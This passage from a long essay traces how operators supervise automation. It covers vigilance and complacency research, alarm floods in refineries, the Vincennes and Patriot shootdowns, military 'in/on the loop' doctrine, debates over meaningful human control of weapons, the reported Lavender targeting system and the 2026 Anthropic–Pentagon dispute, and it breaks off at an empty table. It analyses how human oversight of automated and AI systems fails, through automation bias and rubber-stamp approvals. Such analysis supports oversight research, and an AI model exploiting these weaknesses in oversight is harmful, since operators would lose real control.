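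The decline also does not appear in every task. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals from the start. A control room with hundreds of instruments may be closer to these experiments than to Mackworth's clock.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An observer might become less able to tell a signal from ordinary variation, or might become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

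$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of signals that the observer reports, $F$ is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The result, $d'$, measures sensitivity. Suppose an observer starts with 85% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.7. An hour later, hits have dropped to 70% and false alarms to 1.5%. The $d'$ is still about 2.7, so the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before and has only become more cautious about reporting them. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, $d'$ would have fallen to about 2.2, which would indicate a loss of sensitivity.

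Two papers from 1963 disagreed, with Broadbent and Gregory finding growing caution and Jane Mackworth and Taylor finding falling sensitivity. The 2025 review describes recent challenges to the evidence for falling sensitivity, based partly on how few false alarms many experiments produce. It also considers a simpler explanation, that people stop looking for a while. The difference matters in a plant because a larger warning light might help someone whose sensitivity has dropped, but it won't help someone who is looking elsewhere.

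### Complacency and loss of awareness

Mackworth's subjects mostly had one thing to do, whereas supervisors usually have several. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The subjects kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some subjects, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

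After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those monitoring one with varying reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the routine was. The subjects with other tasks seem to have stopped checking a routine that behaved predictably and turned their attention to their manual work, which explains the results better than tired eyes or boredom alone. In a plant, dividing one's time this way would often be sensible as long as the automation kept working.

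The 40 subjects used a desktop simulation, which left open whether professionals would do better. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not remove it.

Mica Endsley and colleagues studied what happens after a person notices the failure. They focused on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies an expert's rules, at several levels of automation. When the expert system failed and they had to decide alone, those with low situation awareness took longer. People lost less situation awareness when they had kept more control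 over the decisions, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working on information to passively receiving it. This supports Bainbridge's claim that a person needs time to build up a picture of the plant, although a navigation decision in a laboratory is much simpler than a reactor fault.

Endsley and Kaber then studied the parts of the job separately in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the person, the computer or both could monitor the display, generate options, select one and carry it out. The automation failed several times during the trials. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation was working. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered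 worse.

Automating more of the decision making did not always reduce awareness. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and understood the situation better, though overall performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. The effect of a partly automated system therefore depends on which part the person keeps. The study also shows a problem for buyers of such systems, who see the benefit of automating the actions every day but the drawback only when something fails.

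Findings are also mixed on whether manual control makes people better at spotting failures. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one. Bainbridge, however, reported work by Ephrath and Young in which overall control was better by hand when there was a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where pilots had much else to do. Manual control keeps a person informed about one loop but takes attention away from everything else.

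### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge spent most of the 1983 paper looking for ways to make the supervisor's job possible, and did not propose going back to manual control. Nearly every remedy has a drawback.

Bainbridge wrote that operators need alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but that too many flashing red lights confuse them. A screen can show the values the process should have, but a computer that can calculate those values could also compare them with the readings and raise the alarm itself. Operators used to computer displays may be lost if the computer fails, so Bainbridge thought it sensible to wire the most important instruments directly to the plant.

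Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little more every hour, so the level stays on target and the operator sees nothing wrong. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to drop, and by then the leak may be large. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor their own controls for unusual movements and to fail obviously, even though engineers usually admire a system that degrades gracefully.

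If the operator has to check individual decisions, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that a person can follow, even if a faster or more efficient method exists. The company then loses some of the advantage it bought the computer for. Designers also cannot keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, because the operators would stop trusting it.

To preserve manual skill, operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found this laughable, Bainbridge wrote, they had to provide simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general problem-solving strategies as well as specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover unforeseen faults either.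 Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lacked.

### How long an operator needs

The remedies that concerned time were the easiest to turn into engineering rules. Bainbridge sorted failures by how fast they develop. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, it should shut down automatically. If it can drift safely for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, a highly practised response can give the operator time to think.

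In several countries, nuclear safety analysis gives operators no credit for roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident, meaning that the analyst assumes they do nothing useful in that time. If a pipe break would make the water level dangerous in 20 minutes unless a pump starts, the pump must start automatically. If the level would take 45 minutes to become dangerous, the analyst may count on an operator to start the pump, provided that the operator has the necessary information and enough time to act. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 similarly sets minimum times before a designer may rely on an operator's action. The manual operators Bainbridge described also spent about 30 minutes getting to know the state of the plant before a shift.

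Such a rule protects a plant much better from an operator who does nothing than from one who does the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps started automatically, and the trouble came when operators turned them down. Dealing with such mistakes requires better indications and training. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its licensing rules so that reactor operators take part of their operating test on a simulator. This gives them regular experience of rare events, but only those their instructors can foresee.

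### How many alarms an operator can answer

Process plants also faced another problem seen at Three Mile Island, the number of alarms. On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and operators struggled for hours to keep it running. Liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. If they split the alarms equally, each operator had less than five seconds per alarm to notice it, understand it and respond.

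The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists too many alarms as one of several causes. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and maintenance had been inadequate. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of working out where the liquid was going, although the valve would still have been faulty.

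Five years later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a UK-based industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. It treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the first ten minutes after a plant upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, and more than 100 are definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, adopted similar figures. Ten alarms in ten minutes gives an operator one minute for each, which is still not long to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. But the limit gave plants a way to measure what had been a vague duty to supervise.

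Compliance has been uneven. In September 2022, during an upset at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, staff released flammable naphtha from a pressurised vessel. The vapour ignited and killed two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, and found that they overwhelmed the control-room operators and caused delays and errors in their response to critical alarms. AIHA (2024), an American association for workplace health specialists, reports from the investigation that the alarms peaked at 281 in ten minutes, when a person can handle at most ten. Several operators shared the alarms, but even ten operators would have had 28 each. The peak was about as high as the rate at Milford Haven in 1994.

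A plant can have a flood like this and still have a good monthly average. A 30-day month contains 4,320 ten-minute periods. If 3,700 alarms arrive in one night and morning and the rest of the month is silent, the average is 0.86 alarms per ten minutes, which falls within the best category in EEMUA 191 even if one operator receives them all. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore told the refinery, in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, to stop relying on a single monthly average and to analyse individual floods. The refinery has since adopted the EEMUA guidance for upsets. The board closed the recommendation after the refinery began to measure floods daily and to follow up each time an operator's console exceeded a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

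The failure to pass on lessons, which the commission had found at Three Mile Island, also recurred. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists learning from incidents as one of its main safety issues and discusses warning signs from a 2019 incident at the same refinery.

The board also asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual alarm floods to ISA-18.2, covering the number of floods, their duration, the number of alarms in each and the peak alarm rate. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the society agreed and supplied a timetable, and in May 2025 the board left the recommendation open pending the change.

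## How armed forces came to speak of humans in and on the loop, 1988 to 2012

Nuclear engineers can assume that an operator needs 30 minutes and design the plant around that figure, but the enemy determines how much time a military operator has. If a ship's radar picks up a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds. A gun that can hit it only in the last two kilometres has less than seven seconds to do so.

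Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for events this fast, and armed forces already had weapons that could respond automatically. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a command from the crew. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each firing, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), counts it among the first American tactical weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

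The gunners Tustin studied had to keep a gun on its target. At a Patriot console, the computer does the aiming, and the operator's main remaining decision is whether to shoot.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once and shows their positions, courses and speeds. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in endorsing the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that Aegis did not propose what type of aircraft each one was, so people had to judge that themselves.

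The ship's recorded data were accurate and showed an aircraft climbing steadily. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

Under standing guidance, American ships in the region were to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Soon after the airliner took off, an operator checking its identification signal got a single reading of a code that Iranian F-14s used. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment did not automatically follow the airliner away from the airfield. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

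As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and gaining speed, although the petty officer's own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The captain, Will Rogers, was focused on fighting Iranian gunboats, and the large display he was using could not show altitude in real time.

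The crew first detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and General George Crist, the regional commander, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to make it. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and he fired when it was about nine miles away.

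Crist suggested that the petty officer had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", rejecting data that did not fit the story he already had in mind. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably made no difference, since even an aircraft at 13,000 feet was low enough to attack, and the captain had to treat an unidentified contact as hostile until someone proved otherwise. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would not have saved the airliner, and the most important human judgement was to put the burden of proof on the aircraft. Crowe still recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

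The investigators' conclusion that the captain acted reasonably calls for some caution, because the Pentagon was judging its own officers and the investigators had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder. The finding about altitude is much stronger, because it came from the ship's data tapes and contradicted the crew's account.

Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran and found no culpable conduct on the ship. When the first results leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that senior naval officers had feared for the reputation of Aegis, but that the blame had fallen on its operators. By any later definition, this was a weapon with a human in the loop, because people labelled the aircraft, interpreted the data and gave the order.

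### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot was assigned to intercept ballistic missiles and to defend itself against missiles that home in on radar, but not to engage aircraft. The system classified one of the fighters as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so both appeared to be targets the crews were assigned to destroy.

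Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the operators "to trust the system's software". This made sense for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that stopped to question each of the software's labels might be overwhelmed. But the actual attacks were light. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

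A system can be very reliable per flight and still be dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test. But Patriot engaged only eleven targets, the two aircraft and nine missiles, so the shootdowns made up 18% of its engagements. The US Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen.

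The crews had few ways to check the label. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion headquarters. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary gives no timings for either shootdown.

The board called for more operator oversight and control, and said this would require new software, displays and training. An Army briefing went further and recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Manual control might not be enough, since the Vincennes crew misread accurate data. The Patriot crews had a different problem, because they acted on a wrong classification. Giving operators the decision helps only if they also have time and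 an independent way to identify what they are tracking.

### More aircraft per pilot

The US Air Force took up the phrase "on the loop" partly because it was short of pilots. Its Predator and Reaper drones kept up 5 continuous patrols in 2004 and 38 in 2009, according to *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009), a briefing on the service's new plan for unmanned aircraft. Each pilot controlled one aircraft at a time, even while it was flying to and from its patrol area.

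The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) reported a shortage of about 100 pilots for medium and large drones and a need for more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. It proposed letting one pilot and four sensor operators control up to four aircraft at once, but only in "benign operations". The Air Force expected this change to reduce the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%.

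Deptula's briefing gives larger savings in pilots for the whole force. Fifty patrols needed 570 pilots under the existing system, ten for each patrol and 70 for aircraft in transit. Having each pilot control several aircraft would cut the number to 250. Automating half the patrols as well would cut it to 150, of whom only 25 would monitor the 25 automated patrols.

The first figure implies that it takes ten pilots to keep one seat filled around the clock. At that rate, 25 pilots can fill two and a half seats, so each person on duty would be watching about ten patrols. The briefing compared this to a container port that had gone from four operators per crane to one operator for six cranes. But an air force can't control what enters a battlefield the way a port controls what enters its yard. Also, in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, the people who missed the automation's failures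 were the ones with several tasks.

One of the plan's assumptions equates "man on the loop" with Sheridan's supervisory control, but later in the plan the phrase refers to the OODA loop, a military description of decision making in four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The US Air Force expected computers to shorten this cycle so much that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

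The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) made it easier to use the engineering phrase "in the loop" for a person who gives permission to fire. A human in a control loop continually corrects an error. But the obvious place for a human in the OODA loop is the "decide" step, so a person who makes the decision can count as being in the loop without steering anything.

The plan did not authorise machines to kill on their own. Political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for mistakes. Humans would also still be able to override the system instantly. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast, on the same page, that by 2047 the whole cycle might take microseconds or nanoseconds. A person could not perceive a decision that fast in time to override it, and could at most prevent the next one.

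The Air Force replaced the plan in 2014, but its officers kept using the phrase. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker describes taking the pilot "out of the loop" of flying one aircraft and putting the pilot "on the loop" in charge of a fleet. In his account, a human still decides on airstrikes. One mission can therefore have a human on the loop for flying and in the loop for airstrikes, so readers need to know which task the phrase refers to.

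### The two texts of November 2012

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. It sorted robotic weapons by whether the human was in, on or out of the loop. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, which used different terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches the directive's terms to those in *Losing Humanity*.

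| *Losing Humanity* | What the weapon can do | Nearest term in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Select targets and use force only on a human command | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Select targets and use force while a human watches and can stop it | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Select targets and use force with no human input | Autonomous, a term that also covers the supervised kind |

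The match in the first row is loose. The group itself says that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a type of target that an operator has selected, so an operator who has chosen a type of vehicle may never have seen the particular vehicle the weapon hits.

Human Rights Watch also narrowed its middle category, human on the loop. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human supervised it so little that they were effectively out of the loop. This was a sensible correction, but Human Rights Watch gave no measure of how much supervision was enough, whereas the process industry had a figure for how many alarms one operator could handle.

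The directive required designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a human in the loop. Under its default rules, supervised autonomous weapons could defend against sudden or overwhelming attacks but could not select people as targets. Other autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against objects. A weapon outside these limits needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, once before formal development and again before fielding. The policy clearly required human permission for these weapons, but officials could give it years before an attack, without knowing anything about the particular target.

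People read the directive in opposite ways. Human Rights Watch's *US Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) described it as requiring, for the time being, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, described it as clearance to develop autonomous weapons. The default rules support the first reading, but the approval procedure could override them, so the second is closer to what the directive allowed.

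Human Rights Watch criticised the directive's key phrase as unclear, and asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard. The question seems to have been a practical one, since the Air Force's staffing figures had about ten automated patrols for each person on duty. The directive was more specific about weapons that ran over time. A weapon had to complete its attack within the period its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to stop or ask for further human input before continuing.

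In January 2023 the Department of Defense issued a revised directive that kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and again did not require a human in the loop. The revision changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". It kept a senior review for weapons outside the default rules and added a working group to support that review. It also let supervised autonomous weapons defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, as well as staffed bases and crewed ships.

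### From tracking to permission

A wartime gunner needed to know the current error, and learned within seconds whether the last correction had worked. By 2012 the argument was about whether a person had permitted a single event, the engagement. A person can give permission without following any of what led up to it, as Rogers nearly did while watching the gunboats.

The newer question was reasonable, because McRuer and Krendel's kind of control did not address whether the target was the right one. An attack on an airliner can involve perfect tracking. The law of war requires someone to distinguish civilians from combatants, and measures of a loop's stability do not cover that task.

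It is easier to record that a person authorized an attack than that they understood the situation, and the authorization identifies someone to hold responsible. The Vincennes investigation ended with a ruling on culpability, and the Air Force wanted to know who would answer for a machine's mistakes before it let machines decide. The words "in", "on" and "out" describe who can start or stop an attack. They don't describe what that person knows or how long they have to decide, which were the problems on the Vincennes. Article 36, a British campaign group, tried to bring both back into consideration in 2013 by calling for "meaningful" human control.

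## "Meaningful human control" over weapons, 2013 to November 2026

In November 2013 diplomats in Geneva received Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a short memorandum with an example that is a good test of any definition of human control. A person sits at a weapon and presses the fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. The weapon cannot fire without this person, so a human is in the loop. But if an engineer replaced the person with a wire from the light to the trigger, the weapon would hit the same targets at the same moments.

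Article 36 concluded that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not ensure control. It asked governments what would count as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group did not expect any government to defend a weapon that roamed freely and killed people without reporting to anyone. A British defence minister had already promised that year that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 wanted governments to explain what such promises meant, starting with the weapons they already owned.

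### A shell that picks its target

One of those weapons is the sensor-fused artillery shell, such as the German SMArt 155. A commander chooses an area and fires, then has no further say in what the shell hits. The shell's sensors search the area for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and the shell attacks the first match. That match might be a tractor, lorry or school bus, because their engines are also warm.

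A commander who fires such a shell controls it through the description of the target, the size of the area and the length of the search, and Article 36 did not conclude that the shell is out of control. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour drive into the area. The chance that one arrives during a 20-second search is about one in 18. If a drone searched the same area for six hours, an average of 60 would arrive. A commander who checks the area just before firing knows most of what the shell could hit, but can only guess what will be there in the fifth hour of the drone's search.

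The person in the fire button example is present but controls nothing. A commander may control the attack in the shell example, even without being able to change it once it has begun. Definitions of control that classify the first example the same way often classify the second differently.

In April 2016 Article 36 proposed four key elements of meaningful human control:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so users can understand how it works and it fails without causing harm.
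2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings.
3. A person judges and acts in time, and can intervene in time if the weapon operates for longer.
4. The commander is accountable, and so are the people who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

Apart from accountability, Bainbridge's plant operators needed much the same things before they could take over from a machine. The person at the fire button lacks the information and makes no judgement. The shell can meet the standard if the commander has recent information about the area. Article 36 did not propose a limit in square kilometres or minutes, and pointed out that a large stretch of sea may be easier to predict than a smaller area of land.

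### One judgement for each attack

The words "over individual attacks" tie the demand to the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify that the target is a military objective in the circumstances at the time, and to cancel the attack if it turns out not to be. The campaign group Article 36 argued that only people can have these duties. A shell that homes in on engine heat carries out a process that the commander took into account when judging whether the attack was lawful. The shell does not apply the law itself, however sophisticated its program.

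An attack can include several strikes on several objects, so the number of explosions does not show where one attack ends. Article 36 worried that autonomous weapons would encourage planners to define a single attack more broadly. If a month of drone strikes across a province counted as one attack, one commander could approve it on its expected overall results, even if some of the strikes would have been unlawful on their own. Under Article 36's rule, a machine may not go from one attack to another without a new human judgement.

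The rule depends on limits in space and time, which Article 36 left others to set. It is still much stricter than the senior review in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which officials could complete years before anyone fired the weapon. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, which weakens arguments that rely only on its wording.

### Informed approval and deliberate choice

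In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wanted a definition that fitted weapons already in use. Scharre had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. For Horowitz and Scharre, people control a weapon if they make informed, conscious decisions about using it and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon also has to be well designed and tested, and its users well trained.

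The person at the fire button does not meet the requirements, because a light gives no information about the target, but the commander who fires the shell can meet them. The last requirement helps with cases such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which crews made conscious decisions but had been trained to trust a label that was wrong.

Noel Sharkey's *Staying in the Loop* (2016) was stricter. It applied the concept of supervisory control to weapons and reduced Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation to five.

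| Level | How the weapon gets its target | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The standard to aim for |
| 2 | A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
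| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks | Unacceptable |

The fire button is at level 3, where a person approves a program's choice. Sharkey rejected this level because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A person who is given a decision can let it pass without looking for the reasons they would need to make it themselves. Horowitz and Scharre would accept this kind of approval if the person were well informed, but Sharkey would not.

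The experiments on complacency partly support Sharkey, but they do not justify rejecting level 3 in every case, because people with nothing else to do caught the automation's failures very efficiently. An officer with an hour to study one proposed target is in a much better position than one with a queue of targets, although both are at level 3.

The shell also rates poorly on the scale. Unless the commander has already identified the vehicles in the area, it is at level 5, where a program picks the target and attacks it with no chance of a veto.

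### Control with nobody at the button

Two other accounts do not require anyone to be present when the weapon acts. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions they called tracking and tracing in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, however much software lies between them and the result. If a school bus arrives instead of an armoured vehicle, the reason for attacking is gone, and a system that tracks this reason does not fire. Tracking in this sense covers not only an aircraft's position, which the gunners of the 1940s had to track, but also whether the aircraft should be a target, which the control engineers had left out.

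Tracing requires that someone involved in designing or using the system, such as a designer, commander or operator, understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

These conditions unexpectedly imply that a person at the fire button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. If the light comes on only for lawful targets that the commander wants to attack, and the commander understands how the computer behind it works, the system meets both conditions even if the wire replaces the person. If the light sometimes comes on for buses, the system fails the tracking condition unless the person at the button can see the bus and refuse to press.

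This explains why the person at the button seems irrelevant, but it creates a problem of proof. A shell responds to heat, which usually accompanies the reason for attacking but is not the reason itself. Article 36 calls such features "proxy indicators". Testers can check how a weapon treats the buses and tanks they thought of, but they cannot easily show that it will respond to a reason nobody foresaw, such as the presence of prisoners in a captured tank.

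In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof started from how armed forces choose targets. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits. The pilot knows little beyond the coordinates, and so resembles the person at the fire button. But other people have already set the aims of the operation, studied the building, estimated the harm to civilians and matched a weapon to the target. Ekelhof argued that control lies in this whole process, and that looking only at the last person in it misrepresents ordinary military practice.

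By this account, whether humans are in control when someone presses the fire button depends on what happened before the light came on. If analysts checked each target, the person at the button is carrying out their careful decision, but nobody was in control if a program did all of this work.

In a long process, everyone may also assume that someone else has checked the evidence. On the Vincennes, nobody checked the false report that the aircraft was descending before it reached the captain. Spreading control over many people works only if some of them examine the evidence themselves.

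### Objections to the phrase

Critics have complained since the start that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are no clearer until someone works out what they require, and that "meaningful" was meant to start a negotiation about those requirements. This was a reasonable reply in 2016, because the law of war already has open standards, such as the rule against civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. But ten years later the weapons talks still had no number comparable to the process industry's limit on alarms.

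The United States objected to "control" and preferred "judgment". At the same 2016 meeting, its delegation defended that preference with an example much like the fire button. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon, it said, and still exercise little judgment by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the weapon recommended.

The example shows that control is worth little without judgement. Judgement is also worth little if an officer who decides that an attack has become unlawful cannot stop it. Article 36 made this point when it called control necessary for acting on a legal judgement. The practical dispute is about timing. A decision made entirely before launch counts more easily as "judgment" than as "control", which suggests that someone can still intervene after launch.

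Some critics would drop the language of loops. Article 36's fire-button example supports much of their case, because the person pressing the button is in the loop but has no control. Ekelhof's pilot is in the loop for releasing the bomb but hardly at all for choosing the target. The loop phrases are still useful for one narrow purpose, specifying whether a weapon will fire if the person does nothing.

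### Twenty seconds for each target

The fire button was a thought experiment until journalists reported something close to it in Gaza. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

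At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The guidance for process plants allows an operator 60 seconds for each alarm after an upset, three times as long.

The officers also said a check of several hundred names had put the system's error rate at about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there. Confirming that the target was male could catch the system's mistake if it had wrongly marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a man.

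The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their account against records. The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but both could be partly right about the reviews, since the army described what its rules required and the officers described what they did.

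If the officers' account is accurate, these approvals fail Article 36's elements and Horowitz and Scharre's test, because the people approving the attacks had neither the time nor the information to judge them. Sharkey would have rejected the arrangement however long they took. Ekelhof's approach points to an earlier human judgement, when someone saw the result of the sample and accepted a list with a known error rate of about one in ten. That decision had far more effect than any of the 20-second reviews, and a rule that applied only to the last approval would not cover it.

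### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, argued in public over who should set limits on the department's use of the Claude models Anthropic was supplying. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

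Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a statement on 26 February. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He thought fully autonomous weapons might become critical too, but said current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and needed safeguards that did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but according to Amodei the department had not accepted.

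The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement" and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The next day the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court.

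Going by these statements alone, the two sides wanted similar weapons. They disagreed about who should decide when the technology was ready. The department relied on the law and its own rules, including Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. Anthropic wanted a limit in the contract that the department could not change by itself. Its main argument would weaken as the models improved, because it concerned reliability, the first of Article 36's elements.

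Neither side's wording rules out a person who presses the fire button whenever the light comes on. That person is involved, which satisfies Parnell's phrase. They are also in the loop, so the weapon falls outside Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely.

### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

Governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want. The wording on the human role has changed during the talks.

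| Date | Text | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|---|
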